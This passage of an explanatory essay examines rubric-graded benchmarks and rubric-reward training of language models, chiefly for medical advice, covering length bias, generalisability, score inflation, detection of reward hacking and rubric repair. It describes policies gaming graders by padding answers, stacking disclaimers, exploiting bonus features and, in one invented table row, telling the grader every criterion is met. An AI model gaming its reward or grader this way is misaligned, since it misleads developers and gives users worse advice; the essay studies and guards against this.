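| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 95.7 | 95.6 |

The correction moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last on HealthBench. It barely changes the Consensus scores, probably because extra text does little to help a response meet criteria about a few essentials. But all five models score above 94 on Consensus, so that subset hardly separates them.

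Answer length also complicates comparisons between companies' models. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model trained partly with rubric rewards. Without extended reasoning, the model's raw score on the Hard subset was 41.87, compared with 38.59 for GPT-5.6-sol. By OpenAI's formula, answers about 420 characters longer on average would be enough to produce a lead of that size.

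The length correction is only approximate. OpenAI estimated the penalties from its own models, and other companies' models may gain more or less from extra length. The formula also raises the scores of answers under 2,000 characters, so taken literally it would give 12 points on HealthBench to a model that returned nothing. It also doesn't distinguish extra text that explains a warning sign from extra text that makes it harder to notice. The correction therefore makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't replace the missing criterion about prominence.

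### How much depends on the choice of prompts

Testing specialists use generalisability theory to estimate how much a score depends on the particular tasks, markers and occasions that produced it. They treat the score as one of many that the same person, or in a benchmark the same model, could have earned under other acceptable conditions, then estimate how much each condition contributes to the variation.

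*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied the theory to practical tests in schools and the military. In one study, 186 pupils did three science investigations to find out which paper towel absorbed the most water, what electrical parts were hidden in sealed boxes, and which surroundings sow bugs preferred. Trained markers scored consistently, but pupils' results varied a great deal from one task to another. The choice of tasks was the main source of error, so a reliable score needed many tasks.

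Shavelson, Ruiz-Primo and Wiley later qualified this finding in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, after Cronbach and colleagues (1997) pointed out that pupils usually did each task only once. A pupil who did badly on the sow bugs might have had a bad day. A benchmark that samples one answer per prompt has the same problem. Repeating some prompts addresses it, but each repeat must produce a new response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8 per cent of repeated grading requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

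For a ranking of models, the simplest version of the generalisability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mt}^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models' long-run average scores, and $n$ is the number of tasks. The term $\sigma_{mt}^2$ is the model-by-task variance, which is large when different models do well on different tasks. A task that is equally hard for every model doesn't affect the ranking, so the formula has no term for task difficulty.

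Suppose the variance between models is 0.010 and the model-by-task variance is 0.040. With ten tasks, the coefficient is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.004), or 0.71. With 100 tasks, it is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.0004), or 0.96. A coefficient of at least 0.80 would require at least 16 tasks.

This calculation assumes that the tasks are a random sample of everything the score is meant to cover. Suppose instead that every prompt contains all the facts the model needs, so that none tests whether it asks for missing ones. Suppose also that 0.010 of the model-by-task variance comes from models being better at some kinds of prompt than others, and 0.030 from individual prompts. More prompts of the same kind reduce only the second part. For medical advice of all kinds, the coefficient becomes

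$$G = \frac{0.010}{0.010 + 0.010 + 0.030/n}$$

which can never exceed 0.50.

If a benchmark uses only one kind of prompt, an analyst can't tell from its results whether a model is good in general or only at that kind of prompt. Differences in general ability and in ability on that kind of prompt both count as variance between models, so the calculated reliability coefficient looks excellent even if the scores don't generalize to other prompts.

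| Prompts | Coefficient the analyst would calculate | Coefficient for all kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of one kind | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 of one kind | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 25 each of four kinds | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Spreading the same hundred prompts over four kinds of prompt lowers the calculated figure but improves the ranking. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that repeated runs of one grader are similarly limited, since they support conclusions only about that grader and its instructions.

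Results can differ greatly between kinds of task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models on four safety benchmarks and attributed 58.8 per cent of the random variance to models ranking differently on different benchmarks. The coefficient for generalising across benchmarks and test set-ups was 0.25, with a wide 95 per cent interval (0 to 0.88) because the study included so few models. Despite this uncertainty, the study gives little reason to treat one safety benchmark as a stand-in for another.

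The choice of grader limits the coefficient in the same way. If a grader favours certain models, adding prompts repeats the bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated that with a single current grader, the coefficient could not exceed 0.798 on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, however many questions the grader marked. In a test of 11 systems where graders instead chose the better of two answers, the limit rose to 0.986. The study showed each pair in both orders, and the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

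*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. Its five graders differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points but ranked the models almost identically. The models varied widely in ability, which made it easier for the graders to agree on the ranking.

### Two claims and the evidence for each

The table compares a claim about a rubric with a claim about medical advice.

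| Evidence | "Model A meets more of these criteria than model B" | "Model A gives better medical advice than model B" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Both models' scores on the same prompts, with an interval for the difference | Prompts that represent the kinds of advice people seek, with a score for each kind |
| Criteria | The full list, the weights and the scoring formula | Checks that the list covers good advice and that the total reflects how its parts combine |
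| Grader | Accuracy on these criteria, and the same order under a second grader | The same |
| Other measures | None | Experts who haven't seen the rubric prefer A's answers, and people who read them make better decisions |
| Training | None | A's lead holds on measures unlike its training rewards |

Even the narrow claim that one system outscores another on a benchmark may not hold when the grader changes. *Autorubric* compared research agents from Google and OpenAI on 65 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, Google's agent led by 0.692 to 0.620, a statistically significant difference. With Gemini 3 Flash, it led by 0.810 to 0.771, which was not significant. The benchmark's original evaluation, which used an older grader, had put OpenAI's agent slightly ahead.

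The broad claim also needs the convergent evidence that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* calls for, but medical benchmarks don't always supply it. Of the ten models that the *KMed-31B Technical Report* tested with extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score on difficult examination questions and the lowest on HealthBench Hard. The two tests may measure different parts of medical skill, so neither score alone can show which model gives better advice.

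OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes more direct evidence. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel then compared their replies with the models', covering 3,500 responses. Such comparisons can reveal qualities that a checklist misses, but they measure physicians' opinions of the text. They don't show what readers did after reading it, such as whether a parent took a baby to hospital in time.

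### When models have trained on similar rubrics

If a model has never trained on rubrics, its performance on the listed criteria may still indicate how well it does on qualities the rubric omits, much as spelling once helped e-rater predict the quality of an essay's ideas. Training on similar criteria can make performance on them a less reliable indicator of those other qualities. A high score then still shows that the model meets the listed criteria, but it is weaker evidence that the model answers well overall, as the loss of appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows.

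A gain on a model-graded benchmark can be difficult to interpret. With extended reasoning, KMed-31B scored 51.48 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 23.80 for the model it was built from, while its scores on four medical examinations changed by less than 0.3 points. It may have learned to communicate better, which multiple-choice questions don't test, or to write answers that meet more criteria. Blind physician comparisons of answers of similar length would help distinguish these explanations.

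Keeping some test questions secret doesn't solve this problem. Patel and colleagues hold back 205 of their 820 problems, which helps them detect models that have memorised the public ones. But a model that has learned what rubric graders usually reward would do well on both sets.

### What a report should disclose

Readers often lack the information they need to judge even the narrow claim. *Ask Which, Not How Good* examined 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. For *Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, 29 experts looked for weaknesses in how benchmarks define what they measure, choose tasks and calculate scores. Its recommendations include defining the quality being measured precisely, sampling tasks that represent it and justifying the claim that the score measures it.

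*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) turns similar advice into 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. The questions cover the setting, the criteria, the trial runs, the final grading procedure and the evidence that it works. One question is "What do the criteria miss?" Another is whether the developers changed the criteria after trying out the grader, which could have tuned the rubric to the grader's tendencies. Completed cards give outsiders something specific to check, but they don't prove that a score is valid, because developers can list only the omissions they know about.

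For a rubric score, the most useful disclosures are these:

- **Prompts:** who wrote them, how the developers chose them, and which kinds of request are absent.
- **Scoring:** the criteria, weights and formula, with results for each kind of prompt and for critical criteria separately.
- **Grader:** its exact version and instructions, its errors against experts, and the ranking under a second grader.
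- **Uncertainty:** the number of runs, an interval for each difference between models, and the treatment of failed or cut-off answers. In *GIM*, a 2.3 per cent failure rate was enough to push one model's average below that of the same model with less reasoning.
- **Length:** average answer length, with both raw and corrected scores.
- **Training:** any use of the benchmark or similar rubrics to train or select the model. The developers of Cura 1T, another medical model, used feedback from HealthBench to refine its training data, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*.

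An invented summary for a fever benchmark could read: "On 400 English messages written by paediatricians, model A met 62 per cent of the weighted criteria and model B met 58 per cent (95 per cent interval for the difference: 1 to 7 points). Model A also scored higher with a different grader. Model A's answers were twice as long, and its developer trained it on similar rubrics. The benchmark did not test follow-up conversations. We have not tested which model's advice leads parents to better decisions."

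## Watching for score inflation while a model trains

A gap in a rubric may do little harm when a developer scores a model once, but it can do more when the developer trains the model to raise that score. American schools have faced this problem since the 1970s, when states began pressing teachers to raise test scores. Testing specialists call it score inflation when scores rise more than the learning they represent.

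Koretz (2015) traces the warning to 1951 in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*. That year, E. F. Lindquist, who helped develop standardised achievement tests, wrote that widespread use of a test would weaken its correlation with the learning it was meant to indicate, because teachers would start to treat the tested behaviour as their goal.

### How effort moves to what the test rewards

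Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, set out a way to judge whether a rise in scores is real. They divide performance into many elements, such as solving linear equations or reading a graph, and give each element two weights. Its inference weight is its importance to the conclusion that people draw from the score. Its test weight is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, write the test weight of element $i$ as

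$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i}$$

where $\zeta$ is the score and $\pi_i$ is performance on the element. Inference weights have no such formula, because nobody fully specifies what a conclusion like "good at mathematics" covers.

An element with an inference weight but no test weight is an omission, while one with a test weight but no inference weight, such as skill at eliminating wrong options in a multiple-choice question, adds irrelevant variance. Omissions usually do little damage while the stakes are low, because pupils who do well on the tested elements tend to do well on the omitted ones. Koretz (Education Week, 2008) compares a test to a political poll, which questions a small sample to learn about everyone. A poll stops working if a campaign can target the people in the sample and win over only them. Even a test that matches the curriculum perfectly can therefore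 produce inflated scores.

Koretz and his co-authors distinguish seven ways teachers respond to such a test. The table's right-hand column gives invented equivalents for a policy training on a rubric for fever advice.

| Response | In a school | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching more, working harder, teaching more effectively | Extra lessons and better explanations | The policy gets better at recognising an emergency |
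| Alignment | Matching lessons to the published standards | The policy covers the topics in the rubric |
| Reallocation | Dropping topics that the test omits | The policy adds listed facts and stops asking the baby's age |
| Coaching | Memorising the 3:4:5 triangle instead of learning Pythagoras's theorem | The policy names a warning sign without explaining it, because the grader accepts the name |
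| Cheating | Changing pupils' answers | The policy adds a note telling the grader that every criterion is met |

The three responses in the top row normally produce real gains. Alignment can help or harm, depending on what it displaces. Koretz later treated it as part of reallocation.

Reallocation and coaching inflate scores in different ways. Coaching makes the result on a single element wrong, as when a pupil answers correctly by memorising one triangle without understanding the theorem. After reallocation, every single result can be right, but the total is still misleading because the tested elements no longer represent the untested ones. A teacher quoted by Koretz and Béguin described the effect of scoring rubrics in schools: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." The same distinction applies to rubric rewards. Measuring how much of a policy's new credit is false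 can expose coaching, but it would not catch a policy that truly meets every listed criterion while neglecting everything else.

### How much quality a rising score can hide

Suppose half of an answer's quality depends on things the rubric measures and half on things it omits. The score reflects only the measured half. The table shows an untrained policy and two possible results of training.

| | Before training | Mild neglect | Severe neglect |
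|---|---|---|---|
| Measured half | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Omitted half | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Score | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Quality | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.45 |

The score rises by 0.30 in both cases, so a developer who looks only at the score can't tell them apart. With mild neglect, quality still rises by 0.075, and the other three quarters of the score's gain is inflation. With severe neglect, quality falls by 0.05, which is reward hacking. Quality stays the same if the omitted half falls to 0.30, because the losses then exactly cancel the gains. Even if the omitted half stayed at 0.60, quality would rise by only 0.15, because half of it would not have improved.

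Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions whatever the reward omits falls as far as it can. In their model, a person values several attributes and always prefers more of each, but the reward counts only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum. If optimisation settles at a final point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it would free resources for a rewarded attribute, and the reward could still rise.

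Whether the person ends up worse off depends on how low the minimums are and how much the omitted attributes matter. In the example above, if the omitted half fell to zero and the measured half became perfect, quality would still be 0.50, where it began.

Training on a rubric meets these conditions only in part. Developers usually stop long before the reward reaches its maximum, and many add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. Some omitted qualities don't compete with the listed ones. For example, a policy that learns more about fever to satisfy the rubric may also make fewer mistakes on points the rubric doesn't mention. The theorem is most useful for identifying which omissions to watch. Brevity and the prominence of urgent advice are two of them, because each item added to satisfy the rubric lengthens the response and takes some of the reader's limited attention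 away from the urgent advice.

### What audit tests found in schools

Researchers usually look for inflation with an audit test, a second test that covers the same subject but that teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for. If pupils have learned more mathematics, their results should improve on both tests. In the United States, the usual audit is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what pupils know.

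The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) reviews evidence from Kentucky's high-stakes test. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose quickly on the state test without a matching rise on NAEP. Mathematics scores rose on both, but the NAEP gains were about a quarter as large and no better than other states'. High-school pupils also made large gains on the state test that did not appear in their college admission scores. When researchers asked Kentucky's teachers what had contributed a great deal to their schools' gains, over half named familiarity with the test, over half named practice materials, and only 16 per cent named broad improvements in knowledge and skill.

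In another study, researchers gave pupils in a large school district a test that the district had replaced four years earlier. Scores on the old test had fallen since then, although scores on the new test had risen.

Gains don't always disappear on an audit test. In a comparison of state tests with NAEP from 2003 to 2007, scores on both generally rose, though NAEP scores rose less. A smaller gain on the audit test can also have causes other than inflation, such as differences in content or pupils not trying hard on a test that doesn't count. Koretz therefore treats a gap between two tests as likely evidence of inflation only when it is large.

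A developer can avoid some of these problems by scoring the same answers with both the training rubric and a set of held-out criteria. The policy writes each answer only once, so it can't produce a weaker answer for the held-out criteria. The developer still has to check whether the held-out criteria belong to the same construct as the rubric. For example, criteria about tone would be a poor check on a rubric meant to measure only medical accuracy.

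### Audit items inside the test

Separate audit tests are often unavailable, so Koretz and Béguin propose putting audit items into the high-stakes test itself. Content audit items cover material that the ordinary items neglect, and style audit items test familiar material in an unfamiliar form. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of the GRE admissions test in which mathematics questions that closely copied the style and content of others were generally easier than questions that tested the same mathematics in a different style. If results on ordinary items rise much faster than results on audit items, some of the gain is probably inflation.

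It is hard to decide when to add these items. Including them from the start gives a baseline, but the designers must guess which gaps teachers will exploit. If they wait, they can study preparation books and classrooms first. In *Teachers' responses to high-stakes testing*, Koretz and Hamilton (2003) piloted several kinds of survey question about how teachers try to raise scores, and found that questions showing real test items were the most promising. But by the time designers have done this research, the ordinary items may already seem easier than they should, and nobody can go back and give the new items to the original pupils.

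A developer training a language model can keep the untrained model and the answers from every checkpoint. If they notice at step 200 that the policy has stopped asking for missing facts, they can write a criterion about it and score all the earlier answers on it, which gives the new criterion a complete history from the start of training.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of built-in audit items, which used mathematics tests in three grades where researchers had already documented score inflation. The audit items often worked as expected, even though the design was likely to understate inflation.

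A rubric can include audit items for both content and style. Held-out criteria about brevity or missing facts check the content. To check style, a developer can present the same medical problem in another form, such as a rambling message from a grandparent instead of a short question. A policy that has learned only how to answer the usual kind of prompt should do worse on the reworded version.

### Phelps's objection

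The field's standard handbook, *Educational Measurement* (2026), now lists score inflation among the unintended consequences of holding schools accountable for scores. Phelps (2010) disputes the usual explanation in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, arguing that lax test security causes inflation, whatever the stakes.

The argument concerns data published in 1987 by John Cannell, a West Virginia physician, showing that elementary pupils in every state scored above the national average. School districts bought the tests and administered them without outside supervision. Staff could read the questions beforehand, allow extra time and reuse the same form every year. Phelps counts a test as high-stakes only if laws or regulations attach consequences to the result, and by that definition all but one of Cannell's tests had low stakes.

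Koretz uses a broader definition, based on whether teachers feel strong pressure to raise scores. Teachers in the district that changed its test felt such pressure, although they didn't face the kind of formal penalties that later became common. Part of the dispute is therefore about the definition. Phelps is right that Cannell's data can't show that formal consequences cause inflation. The district's results don't settle the matter either, because pupils would also do worse on the old test if teachers had once shown them its questions. The Kentucky survey is better evidence that legitimate preparation can inflate scores, though teachers who had cheated would be unlikely to admit it.

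Experiments with language models can separate the two explanations. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, the policy's prompt contained only the user's message, not the rubric's criteria. The policy learned only from its scores what the rubric rewarded, so leaked criteria can't explain any inflation in those scores.

Phelps's point about security still applies to the audit. Developers who consult the held-out criteria whenever they adjust the reward, or who always keep the checkpoint that scores best on them, gradually turn those criteria into a second training target. They should keep another set of criteria that nobody uses until training ends.

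### A narrow rubric with a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a better grader prevents the problem. They compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of their two training graders. Their panel of three leading models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. Since the judges were the same in both comparisons, the reversal must come from what the researchers asked them to judge.

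The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The judges' instructions partly explain why the other ratings didn't. Judges had to rate conciseness and mark down an answer that listed many items but got several wrong. They also rated factual correctness by the number of false claims, with the lowest rating for five or more, so a longer answer tends to get a lower rating than a shorter one with the same share of false claims.

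That seems to be much of what happened. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. As the policy met more of the criteria about what to include, its answers to a given prompt contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). So the policy probably made more errors because it said more, not because it became less accurate sentence by sentence. The fall in quality is still real, since the true statements in an answer don't help a parent who acts on a false one.

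The gains were also uneven across types of criterion. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, explored whether shifts in the relative difficulty of test items could help separate real gains from inflated ones. Mahmoud and colleagues' figures allow a simple version of this check.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
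|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Is free of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a stated fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Disclaimers improved most, probably because the same sentence can serve for almost any prompt. Specific facts carried about half of the weight but improved much less, whereas a policy that had mainly learned more medicine would probably have improved on them at least as much as on disclaimers. Overall, scores on criteria about what to include rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while scores on criteria about what to avoid, including factual errors, fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Because the second change is small, the decline that the other judges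 reported was barely visible in the rubric score.

A stronger grader reduced the damage. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weaker grader and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Even in the mildest case, science with the stronger grader, the trained policy won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons.

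On HealthBench prompts, the same medical policy lost less. Its overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 407 of the 718 pairs that produced a clear winner under both methods. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the pattern was weaker because HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding faults. That weighting could affect the HealthBench scores, but it can't explain the rubric-free ratings, since the policy had trained on the original rubrics and the judges never saw HealthBench's criteria. The prompts are a likelier reason, which suggests that the size of the loss depends on what people ask.

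The researchers acknowledge other limits to the study. They did not change the rubric and train again, so the link between the type of criterion and the loss of quality is a correlation. The judges are language models and may share faults with one another and with the training grader. Each configuration was trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides more direct evidence that an omission can cause such a loss, because adding a criterion recovered some of the lost quality.

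### Reading several measures together

A developer can watch for these changes by recording a few measures at regular intervals during training. The invented log below continues the earlier example. The second grader applies the same rubric as the training grader but comes from another company.

| Step | Training reward | Second grader | Held-out criteria met | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
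| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 3,900 |
| 150 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 5,600 |

Up to step 50, the gain looks real. Between steps 50 and 100, both graders' scores rise while the policy meets fewer held-out criteria, which suggests that the rubric omits something. Between steps 100 and 150, the training reward rises by another 0.10 but the second grader's score barely changes, so the policy is probably also exploiting the training grader's mistakes. If the developer trusts the second grader and gives both halves of quality equal weight, quality rises from 0.50 to about 0.54, then falls to 0.515. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have kept the last checkpoint.

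With 400 independent verdicts at each step in such a log, a pass rate near 0.60 can move by about 0.07 between steps by chance. The fall in the pass rate on held-out criteria from 0.60 to 0.50 is larger than that, but the further fall to 0.45 would not be convincing by itself.

Developers should start checking early, since most of the damage reported in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came within 50 training steps. They should also compare answers to the same prompt over time. Mahmoud and colleagues found that pooling all prompts hid the link between rubric scores and false claims, because difficult prompts had both low scores and many errors.

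Held-out criteria don't cover qualities their writers overlooked, and checking scores against another grader's can expose grading errors but not qualities missing from the rubric.

Answer length is easy to measure and doesn't require a judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weaker grader and 2.8 times as long with the stronger one. But a longer answer may be better, and answers can get worse without getting longer, as when a policy stops asking the baby's age. Counting the claims and checking how many are false shows whether the extra text adds errors. This requires a model that can find and check the claims, and it doesn't measure whether true statements are useful.

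### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They place the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it. The signal, which they call the self-internalization gap, is

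$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\big[\ell_t(o \mid x) - \ell_t(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the rubric, and $\ell_t$ is the average log-probability per token that the policy at step $t$ assigns to answer $o$. The average gap is normally negative because answers written with the rubric are less probable without it. If the log-probability is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the first figure to −1.0, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which means the policy now answers more as it would if it could read the rubric.

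This works because models are good at following a rubric in their prompt. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 by the panel's standard with the criteria in its prompt and 0.25 without them. The answers written with the rubric therefore give the policy a high and fairly stable target.

The signal followed the panel's scores closely in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weaker grader, it peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or fell, while the training reward kept rising until about the end. The signal's peak was always within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping at the signal's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13 per cent below the best, compared with up to 1.81 per cent below for stopping when the training reward was highest. Computing the signal requires access to the policy's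 probabilities, which anyone training the model has.

But the signal can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it only measures progress toward the rubric. With the stronger grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have continued. Yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the trained policy. The signal is therefore useful for deciding when the policy has stopped learning from a weak grader, and only once other evidence shows that the rubric is worth learning.

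### Finding when exploitation begins

Developers can test a method for detecting score inflation only if they know when the inflation started, and in ordinary training they don't. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created cases where the start is known, using a test environment called CHERRL. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a feature unrelated to the task. The feature was either certain words, a particular format, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself.

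The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. To date the start of exploitation, the researchers looked for a growing gap between the rewards with and without the bonus, and for the spread of the feature among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and chose the training step that came up most often. Exploitation began as early as step 68, for blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in an instruction-following task.

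Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. In both tasks, the order of the three starting times matched the strength of that association, though six runs is a small sample. If the pattern holds more widely, length should be among the first features a policy exploits, because longer answers are often more complete. Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread quickly, and its frequency rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps. Checks every few hundred steps would therefore often come too late.

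A general benchmark can miss the change. A policy trained on the instruction-following task with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for one trained without a bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, with 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge in that benchmark rewards some of the same features.

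They also built an agent that reads the training log to find when exploitation starts. It is given each prompt, answer, rubric and total score, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a feature that may have spread, counts how often it appears and narrows down the step at which it became common. The best version detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined the policy's written reasoning one step at a time missed exploitation in three of the six runs, and giving them the scores didn't help. Much of the agent's advantage probably comes from comparing answers across time, since a single answer that ends with a blessing looks harmless.

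In all six runs, the model exploited a single known feature, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or whether it could tell apart several features exploited at once. CHERRL also treats the rubric score without the bonus as the measure of quality, so it can reproduce a biased grader but not an incomplete rubric. To use such an agent to find what a rubric omits, a developer could ask it to report every large change in the answers, even those that look harmless, and have clinicians decide which ones matter.

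## Repairing an incomplete rubric

When scores and quality diverge, adding criteria helps only if a criterion is missing. If the grader gives false credit, a longer rubric offers it more chances to do so. Yu and colleagues reduce false credit by having a language model copy a value out of the answer, such as a time or an option letter, and a program compare it with the correct one. The model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that instead. The method works only for criteria with a definite value, which most medical criteria lack.

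*RAR²* (2026) addresses unstable verdicts by grading each criterion several times and dropping it from the reward if the differences between answers are probably smaller than the grader's remaining noise. Developers can exempt criteria that must stay. A small policy trained with this filter scored 49.7 on held-out HealthBench conversations, compared with 46.2 when the reward averaged the repeated verdicts on every criterion. Making the grader always choose its most probable next word made its verdicts steadier but reduced its agreement with experts by more than 15 per cent.

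### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, find missing criteria by trying to write bad answers that pass the rubric. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric drafted by a language model and alternates between attack and repair. In the attack, a model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the user, and describes the answer's fault. If the grader passes the answer on every criterion, a judge that hasn't seen the rubric decides whether the fault is real and serious. In the repair, a model revises the rubric so that the answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

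In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a check on the location. Rubricon also generates answers to satisfy a whole rubric, but it aims for good answers and then identifies what they lack. For the fever rubric, an attack might produce an answer that includes every warning sign the rubric lists, but only after two pages on home care. The rubric would gain a criterion about prominence only if the judge rated the placement a serious fault.

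The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. The table gives the average accuracy, with half credit for ties.

| How the rubric was written | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drafted from the question alone | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible faults, without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| Revised using answers that passed but had no deliberate fault | 72.8% |
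| Strongest competing method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The gain didn't come from longer lists. On one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 general questions, then tested them on HealthBench Hard, whose criteria the method had never used. Their rubrics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score across five qualities from 28.9 to 32.2, while the best competing rubrics raised it to 30.8. Its communication score rose from 52.7 to 56.3, whereas three of the four competing methods lowered it.

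RubricArmor needs many model calls for each prompt, although it stops early on more than half of them. It may also help less when a stronger model drafts the rubric. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose by 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but by only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, which started at 85.4 per cent. One model plays every role except the grader, so the attacker and the judge may overlook the same faults.

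### Separating the best answers

The strongest competing method in that comparison came from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*. They argue that a reward must above all rank the best answers correctly. Suppose an answer's true quality is its rank among the original model's answers, from 0 to 1, and the reward has the same spread but may order the answers wrongly. If training reaches its optimum under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy's expected quality is

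$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with reward $u$. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards. With $\beta$ at 0.02 and a perfect ranking, the trained policy beats the original model 98 per cent of the time. Reversing the order of the best tenth of answers lowers this to about 92 per cent, while reversing the worst tenth makes almost no difference.

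One method refines the rubric before training. Strong models write 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4.1 compares the two that score highest under the current rubric, then adds or sharpens a criterion based on what distinguishes them. The process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

A medical policy trained on the first-draft rubrics scored 0.300 on HealthBench. Training on refined rubrics gave 0.291 when the refinement used one pair of answers from a weaker model, 0.316 with one pair from a stronger model, and 0.351 with four pairs from a varied group of strong models. These scores are better evidence than the study's win rates, because GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons behind the win rates. On pairs of relatively good answers, the refined rubrics matched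 GPT-4.1's preference only 47.9 per cent of the time, compared with 40.3 per cent for the first drafts, counting ties as errors.

The method compares the answers that score highest on the current rubric, so it can reveal only some of the rubric's flaws. If the rubric rewards padding, the top two answers may both be padded, and comparing them won't show that a shorter answer would have been better.

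### Rewriting the question

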